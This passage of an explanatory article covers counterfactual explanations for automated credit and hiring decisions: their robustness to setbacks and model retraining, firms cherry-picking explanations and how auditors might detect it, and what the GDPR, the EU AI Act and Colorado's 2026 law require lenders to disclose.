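A lender can allow for setbacks when it chooses which counterfactual to send. For features the person would need to change, the computer adds the worst plausible setback to the distance for each option. On the scale used earlier, gaining 40 points is a distance of 2.67 for card balances and 4.00 for payment history. If a bad month could undo 25 points on balances, while on-time payments stay on the record, the distance for balances would rise to 4.33 and payment history would become the better advice. This method doesn't work for features the person would need to keep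 the same, because with a complex model a small change in a feature might undo the desired decision even when a large one would not. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore try 64 random variations of these features and count how many still produce the desired decision.

They tested both precautions on five datasets, using neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. An ordinary search seldom found the cautious counterfactual by chance. On the credit data, its result roughly matched the counterfactual that allowed for both kinds of setback in 27 percent of cases for the random forest and 6 percent for the neural network. After random setbacks, the total effort of following an ordinary counterfactual could reach 5 or 10 times the original estimate, and over 100 times on the income data. Without setbacks, the cautious counterfactuals took between 1 and 7 times the effort originally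 estimated.

The protection was much more reliable for the features the person had to change. On the credit data, allowing for setbacks to the other features did little to keep recovery possible, and sometimes made it less likely. Virgolin and Fracaros also guessed the sizes of the setbacks and assumed that features vary independently.

That assumption excludes the job change, a single action that raises one feature and lowers another. In 2021, Amir-Hossein Karimi and others proposed that methods should recommend actions instead of feature values, and use a causal model to work out the consequences, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026). If a job change added 10 points for income and took away 15 for time in job, such a method would show a net loss of 5 points. A lender could easily include those two effects, but would find it much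 harder to predict how a move to a cheaper city would affect someone's salary, savings and debts.

Some consequences of following a recommendation lie outside the model. Barocas and colleagues mention a person who wants a new job for its health insurance. If a lender recommends staying longer in the current job, that person is unlikely to do so and would lose something important by staying.

### What if the model changes?

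Paying off a card can take a year, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues suggest this could happen because of a recession, or because many borrowers change their behaviour in response to the lender's explanations. If the lender raised its pass mark from 200 to 210, an applicant who had followed the advice and reached 200 would be 10 points short.

Some methods protect against this by recommending a change that should still work after the model is retrained once. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) instead considers models that are updated many times in small steps. These updates can gradually invalidate a counterfactual without anyone noticing, so the paper concludes that a system must keep regenerating or repairing its explanations. A lender would then have to write again to people it had refused months earlier.

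*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines model updates caused by the advice itself. If thousands of applicants pay off their credit cards because a lender recommended it, low balances may become a less reliable sign of a good borrower, and a model trained on the new records may give fewer points for them. The paper calls a recourse method performatively valid if people whose changes would have satisfied the old model also satisfy the new one, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

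Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. As Barocas and colleagues describe the proposal, a lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if its model had since changed. This would move the risk of retraining to the lender, which decides when to retrain. But the lender would sometimes have to lend to people who were bad risks according to its newer evidence. The lender might respond by recommending larger changes than necessary or by setting a short expiry date.

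A promise would also need terms that settle whether it covers the applicant who raised card balances to 70 points but changed jobs. If it does, the lender must ignore a real change in the applicant's circumstances. If it doesn't, the lender must say in advance which features have to stay the same, which would make the letter much longer.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes sharing the burden of keeping advice valid by using model multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform about equally well. For example, a lender retraining its model could choose from several equally accurate versions the one that still approves most of the people who followed its earlier advice.

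### When a bigger improvement makes things worse

Some models are not monotonic, which means that moving a feature in the favourable direction can make the decision worse. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their current job over people with five or more. Under such a model, an applicant who overshoots the recommended value or only partly reaches it can end up worse off than before.

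Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a lender would use, or be allowed to use, a model that rewarded a lower income. Cheon and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model on public credit data and found that it did this. One applicant had a monthly income of 4,100. With everything else unchanged, the model would have approved them only if their income fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent, refused them at 55 percent, and approved them again at 50 percent.

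Applicants cannot see such oddities in a list of feature names. Cheon and colleagues looked for features that could reverse a refusal when changed alone, still reversed it when changed beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction people would expect. Fewer than 7 percent of the lists based on SHAP or LIME contained such a feature.

Lenders can make overshooting harmless by requiring the model to be monotonic when they train it. An applicant who knows which way to change a feature can then safely change it as far as possible.

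### Losing the chance to object

Omission can also stop someone from challenging a decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records contain the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank's counterfactual gives the ratio that would have been low enough, she can see that hers is already lower, so there must be a mistake. If the counterfactual mentions her savings instead, she learns nothing about the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm its records, which would work for an error in any feature.

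Discrimination is harder to find when explanations include only a few features. A rejected job applicant might need to know whether they would have got an interview if they had been white, a man, or both. It might have taken both changes to get one. If each sensitive feature has one alternative value, checking every combination of three features takes 7 counterfactuals, and checking five takes 31.

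The features that support an objection to a decision are often ones that people cannot change, and methods designed for advice leave those features out. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that one counterfactual can both advise people and help them object. They also point out that a firm may not want people to discover its errors, since that could damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

### How much choice does the firm have?

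Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compare several counterfactual methods on one refused applicant from the Australian Credit data, a research dataset with 14 features. The methods produced eight different counterfactuals, and the table shows six of them.

| Method | Number of changes | Features changed |
|---|---:|---|
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
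| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account, time at residence |
| NICE, version for sparsity | 4 | Time at residence, job status, time in employment, savings |
| NICE, version for proximity | 5 | The same four, and age |
| WIT | 14 | All features |

Goethals and colleagues observe that a firm could get any feature into the explanation by switching methods. That is true here partly because WIT changed every feature, including the applicant's age, which it raised from 16 to 278 on the dataset's scale. The two shortest explanations are stronger evidence of the firm's freedom to choose, because each changes only one feature, and it is a different feature in each.

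A firm might use this freedom to hide discrimination or a mistake, to discourage unwanted applicants by giving them harder advice, or to make money. For example, an employer could tell a rejected applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview, and advertise a Python course beside the explanation. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender has to choose a target interest rate for its counterfactual, and could choose the most profitable one. A borrower who wanted only a cheap loan might then learn how to qualify for an expensive one and assume that no cheaper loan was available.

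These scenarios are hypothetical, but a firm can choose explanations arbitrarily even without a bad motive. Goethals and colleagues cite research by Satyapriya Krishna and others indicating that most developers settle conflicts between explanations by rules of thumb, such as personal preference.

### Could an auditor detect the selection?

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could catch a firm that selects explanations to suit itself. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the rule the firm should follow. In their test, the firm uses a random forest trained on census data. For each person, the firm runs DiCE ten times with different random seeds and avoids results that change sex, relationship or marital status.

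If the firm claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor could see that this was false by rerunning the code for ten people. The same ten cases did not expose a false claim to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, and only 8 of the first 100 cases did.

Sparsity does little to limit a firm's choice of explanation because many explanations are equally short, as those based on card balances and payment history are on the scorecard. A firm can also pick its rule for choosing between explanations after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues give an invented example in which the shortest explanation for a refused woman changes her income and gender. If the firm claims to minimise straight-line distance instead, the best explanation changes her income, type of employment contract and age. The second explanation is only slightly closer, at a distance of 1.025 compared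 with 1.044, but choosing it lets the firm leave gender out of the letter.

An auditor can't count on cherry-picked explanations being worse. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs changed fewer features. Rerunning the explanation method affected the number of changes more than retraining the model with a different random seed did, and switching to another version of DiCE made a larger difference to other measures of quality. A firm can therefore get a different explanation without altering its model.

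### Why is it hard to choose well for someone else?

A lender could try to choose the most helpful explanation for each applicant. To judge whether someone should change jobs or wait for a raise, it would need to know about their health, their family and any plans to study. Barocas and colleagues call this problem the autonomy paradox. Explanations should help people run their own lives, but a lender that tailors them must either guess what is good for each person or invade their privacy to find out.

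Barocas and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its social setting. Friends may know that somebody has a sick parent, but a lender that learned this from social media would break those norms. If lenders used such data in their decisions, people might hide or change their friendships to protect their credit.

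Giving up information can increase a person's autonomy. People tell their lawyers very private things and let them make important decisions, and few would call that a loss of autonomy. But a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interests, while a lender generally has no such duty.

The paradox is most serious when a lender has to pick one explanation without consulting the applicant. Asking "Do you need the loan within six months?" would reveal fairly little about the applicant and rule out a lot of unsuitable advice. But even then, a lender that knows an applicant is in a hurry could charge more.

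### Offering several explanations

If the lender sends separate counterfactuals for card balances and payment history, the applicant can choose between them using knowledge the lender lacks. The lender then has less power to steer the applicant and doesn't have to ask about their private life. But it still decides which counterfactuals to include. DiCE, for example, lets the lender specify which features may appear, as Goethals and colleagues note. Sending two counterfactuals reveals little about the model, but sending a separate one for every feature could reveal enough to reconstruct a linear model.

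Upadhyay and colleagues tried this remedy in their internship experiment, but giving people two counterfactuals did not ensure that they made full use of their private knowledge of the timetable.

A set of counterfactuals also doesn't show what else might change when an applicant changes jobs. Barocas and colleagues suggest studying how earlier applicants in similar circumstances eventually succeeded. Advice based on those records would at least describe steps real people had managed to take, including any changes that usually happen together.

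### Letting applicants test their own plans

A simulator would let the applicant enter the new job before accepting it and see that the total would be 185. It would need a field for time in job, which would show the applicant that the feature counted. Credit Karma's simulator covers credit scores, not a particular lender's decisions.

The main objection is that unlimited exact scores would let outsiders rebuild the model. Huang and Grote propose letting each person ask a limited number of questions of their choice. If the lender answered only yes or no, ten questions would have at most 1,024 patterns of answers, far too few to identify a large model's weights. But many applicants could still pool their answers.

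When explanations are limited, people need to ask the right questions. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose personality test results counted against him. He knew about his condition but may not have realised that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that a case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes should help people choose their questions. They only sketch this proposal, without testing it or estimating its cost, and they accept that case workers would make explanations considerably more expensive.

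### Naming the features to hold steady

A sentence such as "This assumes that your time in your current job does not fall" would have most directly protected the applicant who changed jobs. It would have revealed the name of a feature but no weights.

It is difficult to decide where the list should end. An applicant with exactly 200 points would be refused if they lost points on any of the other five features, so a complete list would name all five. For a model with 250 features, the list could include 249. The lender could keep it short by naming only features that people often worsen by accident, such as time in job and recent applications.

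It could also recommend a margin. If the applicant raised card balances to the full 75 points and payment history to 30, the total would be 215, and the job change would bring it down to exactly 200. The warning about time in job would then matter less, but the applicant would have more to do. Virgolin and Fracaros' random variations are one way to find the features that most need a warning. However, they tested the method on datasets, not with applicants, and its results on credit data were poor.

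### Disclosing how the firm chose

Barocas and colleagues think that, at an absolute minimum, decision makers should disclose how they select the features in an explanation. A lender could state, for instance, that it compares each applicant with the average of all applicants and lists the four largest gaps. This would reveal almost nothing about the weights and would make it harder for the lender to switch methods from one applicant to the next, but it would not help the applicant who changed jobs.

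The census test by Hinns and colleagues shows that even when a firm shares its code and random seeds, an auditor can confirm only that the stated method could have produced the explanation. The firm may have tried other methods first and not disclosed them. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on standard methods for each field, with rules for choosing random seeds in advance.

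Disclosing the type of model can help too. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear scorecard, and two refused applicants compare letters. According to the letters, one would have got the loan if she had been a man, and the other if he had been a woman. A linear model cannot favour men in one case and women in the other, so something in the lender's account must be false. But such contradictions will be rare if the lender keeps gender out of its letters.

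### A duty to act in the applicant's interest

Barocas and colleagues also suggest exploring fiduciary duties, which require people in positions of trust to put someone else's interests first. Lawyers and some financial advisers owe such duties to their clients. A lender with this duty could not choose a counterfactual to get the most profitable interest rate, and it would have to warn an applicant about an obvious trap such as changing jobs. The duty would not reveal anything about the model. Applicants could share private information more safely, though the lender would still need that information to know their interests.

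The duty has a long history in law and other professions, but it is an awkward fit for lenders, because a lender makes money from the borrower it would be advising. Legal scholars have debated for years whether companies that hold personal data should have similar obligations. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because an applicant would have to prove that the lender had a better explanation and chose not to send it. The lender may be the only one who knows this, so the duty would probably have to require it to keep a record of every explanation it generated.

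## Do European and US state laws ask for a short list or for more?

A US lender that sends refused applicants four specific and accurate reasons has usually met its federal duty to explain. Applicants in the European Union can ask for more, and a new Colorado law will add to the federal notice from 1 January 2027. Most of these laws keep the first letter short, or require no letter, and give people a right to ask for further information.

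### What does the GDPR require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and get a copy. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. This right applies at least to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

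The article does not specify how much of the logic a firm must disclose. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, because such a right appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble. They presented counterfactuals as a way to give people meaningful information anyway, because a counterfactual shows how the decision depended on a person's data and may help them contest the decision.

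### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

The leading case on Article 15(1)(h) is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman known in the proceedings as CK. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain the assessment to her, and the company objected that it would have to reveal a trade secret. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight.

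In October 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient. The company disclosed nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court.

There were also signs that the company's information was wrong. That information showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

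The court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the value she received on each factor, the ranges of data that earn the same value, and the mathematical formula. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. A similar order would require the lender with the six-feature scorecard to disclose most of the points table along with other applicants' results.

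### What did the Court decide?

The Court of Justice read Article 15(1)(h) more broadly than Wachter and colleagues had. On 27 February 2025, it held that the article itself gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. Even if its model is complex, the firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

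But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without first understanding the reasons.

Firms can still publish their formulas, as SCHUFA does, and some formulas are simple enough for most applicants to follow, such as adding up six numbers and comparing the total with 200. The lender with the scorecard might therefore meet the standard by giving applicants the points table and a short explanation.

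The Court also gave qualified support to counterfactuals. It suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court could find it transparent enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

CK's right to see her data and check it for mistakes comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), so it does not depend on what the explanation includes. The right also covers the credit profile the company produced about her. If that profile differed from the result the company gave her, the company had to explain the difference.

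Austrian law generally denied people access to information when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that such a general exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

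### Would a short list satisfy the Court?

A letter that gave only "payment history" and "length of credit history" would probably not be enough, because the applicant would not learn that the lender had also used four other features, or that it had added up points and compared the total with a pass mark.

It is harder to judge whether a single counterfactual is enough. The Court's suggestion about different data is the best support for using one, but the Court left the decision to the Austrian court. The suggestion also comes right after the requirement that people can understand which of their data the firm used, and a letter that mentioned only card balances would not meet that requirement on its own.

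The Court's wording could also mean more than one counterfactual, because a variation in the data "taken into account" could include all six features. On the scorecard, the applicant would learn that 60 points for payment history or 70 for card balances would have been enough, and that no improvement in any one of the other four features would have been enough alone. This explanation is still short, and it reveals only two of the numbers needed to reconstruct the scorecard.

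The safest letter for this lender would name all six features, explain in a sentence how the lender combines them, and add the two counterfactuals. For a model with 250 features, the full list might be too long, because the GDPR also requires explanations to be concise. The lender could group the features on the first page and attach the full list, but the judgment does not settle how broad the groups could be.

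The explanation must also be true, which is difficult for the recipient to check. The expert wanted CK to have other people's scores, but those would first go to the authority or the court, and she would not automatically get them. A person who suspects that an explanation is false therefore depends on one of those bodies to investigate.

### The AI Act's "main elements"

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates another right to an explanation. It entitles people to obtain from the firm or agency that used an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

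The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in an annex to the act. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. For a fully automated refusal, an applicant would use the GDPR. But if a loan officer treats the lender's score as one consideration among several, the decision might not count as automated under the GDPR, and Article 86 could then apply.

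"Main elements" resembles "principal reasons" in that both allow the firm to be selective. But the elements of a decision can include more than features. If an officer refused the applicant with 160 points, the main elements might include the score, the pass mark and the officer's reason for not making an exception. Article 86 also requires an explanation of what the system contributed, whereas Regulation B's commentary does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

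The US rule is stricter in other ways. A US lender must send its reasons or offer to supply them, while under Article 86 the person has to ask. Article 86 also has no equivalent of the US commentary's two methods for choosing reasons, so firms have more freedom to decide which elements are the main ones.

The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear. The AI Act originally set it as 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the parts of the act that define and regulate high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 at the latest, but not Article 86 itself. If the postponement takes that form, an applicant could argue that the right already exists, and a lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the delayed parts apply. The GDPR is the safer basis for a request in the meantime.

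### What must Colorado lenders disclose?

Colorado's new law replaces one from 2024 that the state never implemented. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when software that produces scores, rankings or recommendations "materially influences" a decision, so a firm cannot avoid it just by having an employee make the final choice.

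The trade newspaper American Banker summarised the law as requiring banks to show customers "all data used by AI to deny a loan or new account" (Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The text of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires less than that, and in stages:

- Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the firm must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information.
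- If the person asks, the firm must give the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data used. It has to do so only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.
- The person can also ask for instructions on how to obtain their data and correct mistakes in it, and for a human to review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

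The difference between categories and data matters to an applicant looking for an error. A lender could truthfully say that it used payment records from a credit bureau, but the applicant would have to make a further request to find out that the records include a missed payment on somebody else's card.

The right to correction covers factual data but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could get the missed payment removed and ask for a new decision, but could not demand a correction to the score. The act also lifts several exceptions in the state's privacy law when people ask to correct data, but not when they ask to see it. On this wording, some people may have a right to correct data that they have no matching right to see.

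The act does not expressly require the firm to give its reasons. The text alone does not make clear whether "a description of the decision" has to include the features that counted most. The bill as introduced in the Colorado General Assembly required a human reviewer to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output, but it did not require the firm to tell the applicant what those factors were.

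Federal law already requires lenders to give refused borrowers reasons. A lender can also use its federal notice to comply with the Colorado act, but only if the notice meets Colorado's requirements, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *The New Colorado AI Act*, calls this a "limited disclosure safe harbor". A lender could keep its four reasons and add a paragraph about the software's role and the applicant's rights. A rejected tenant or job applicant may have no federal list of reasons, so the gap in the act matters more to them.

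Colorado, unlike the EU, also lets a firm withhold a trade secret without first showing it to an authority or a court, as long as the firm tells the person that it is withholding something. Without that notice, someone who receives a short list may not realise that anything is missing.

### What do Colorado's rules add?

The act left much of the detail to the state's attorney general, who published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The state has since adopted its rules, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They explicitly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they can affect people who already have a loan. They also specify when a firm may decline a request for human review.

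According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would have required a firm to acknowledge a request for such a review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. It would also have barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making software to help. The state revised the draft before adopting it, so these terms may have changed.

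California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the two states have very different thresholds for which firms and systems they cover. A lender that operates in both states may therefore owe different explanations to applicants it refused for the same reason.

### A few reasons first, and the rest on request

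The table compares what people get without asking with what they can request.

| Law | Without a request | On request |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons, or an offer to supply them | Principal reasons, if the lender only offered them |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | General information about the logic, usually around the time the firm obtains the data | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied, and a copy of the person's data |
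| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing under this article | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado's act | A description of the decision and the system's role, and an explanation of rights | Categories and sources of data, instructions for obtaining and correcting data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

None of these laws requires a firm to put everything in its first letter. They allow it to give a few reasons first and supply fuller information to anyone who asks.

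The first page of the scorecard lender's letter could give the score of 160 and the pass mark of 200. It could also say that payment history and length of credit history were furthest below the average for applicants who just passed, and that the applicant would have passed with 70 points for card balances if nothing else had got worse. On request, the lender would provide all six features, the value it holds for each, and the source of that value.

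This would give a US applicant the principal reasons, as long as the letter kept them separate from the advice about card balances. It would also go beyond the text of Colorado's act by providing values instead of categories. Under the GDPR, the lender would do better to name all six features on the first page, since people must be able to understand which data it used. The lender should not require a second request for the rest, because an applicant who has made a GDPR request has already asked for it.

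The main weakness of layering is that people have to know when to ask. Aisha, the mortgage applicant in Huang and Grote's example, would have no particular reason to request her full data if the first page mentioned only her savings, even though the bank's mistake was in the second layer. The lender could avoid this by printing all six values on the back of the letter. If there were 250 features, the lender could put the values in the applicant's online account, where checking them takes one click instead of a formal request.

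Full data can also be hard to use, because someone who receives 250 values in alphabetical order will not know which to check first. The lender could instead sort them by how much each lowered the score, which would reveal something about the model, but much less than the weights would.

### What do lenders and consumer advocates object to?

Most objections in Colorado concern the rules' cost and timing. At the October hearing, banking, technology and other business groups complained of possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that the revised draft still went beyond the statute in several places and set requirements firms could not realistically meet (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the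 Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

The Chamber asked for a grace period, a staged start, or at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapted, but Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The Chamber also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

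These are reasonable concerns about a law that takes effect only weeks after the state adopted its rules. They apply more to human review than to disclosing data, because a review takes an employee's time for each applicant who asks, while a lender already holds the values its model used and can send them automatically. Lenders that buy their models may find disclosure harder, because they depend on the developer for some of the information.

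Consumer advocates want the rules to require more. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay jointly urged the state to strengthen them. In a comment published as *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asked for reasons specific to the decision. Thornhill argued that people need to identify the basis for a decision and investigate what may be wrong before they can use a human review effectively.

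Thornhill points out a real weakness in the statute. An applicant who knows only that a lender used "credit bureau data" can ask for a review but cannot tell the reviewer what to check. The applicant needs two or three specific reasons and the values behind them, because a reason such as "payment history" does not show which payment the lender has recorded as late.

Enforcement could matter as much as the wording. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties, and until 2030 a firm will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general takes action, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. An applicant who gets a vague answer can complain to the attorney general but has no new right to sue. CK was able to go to court herself, but the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found in her favour.
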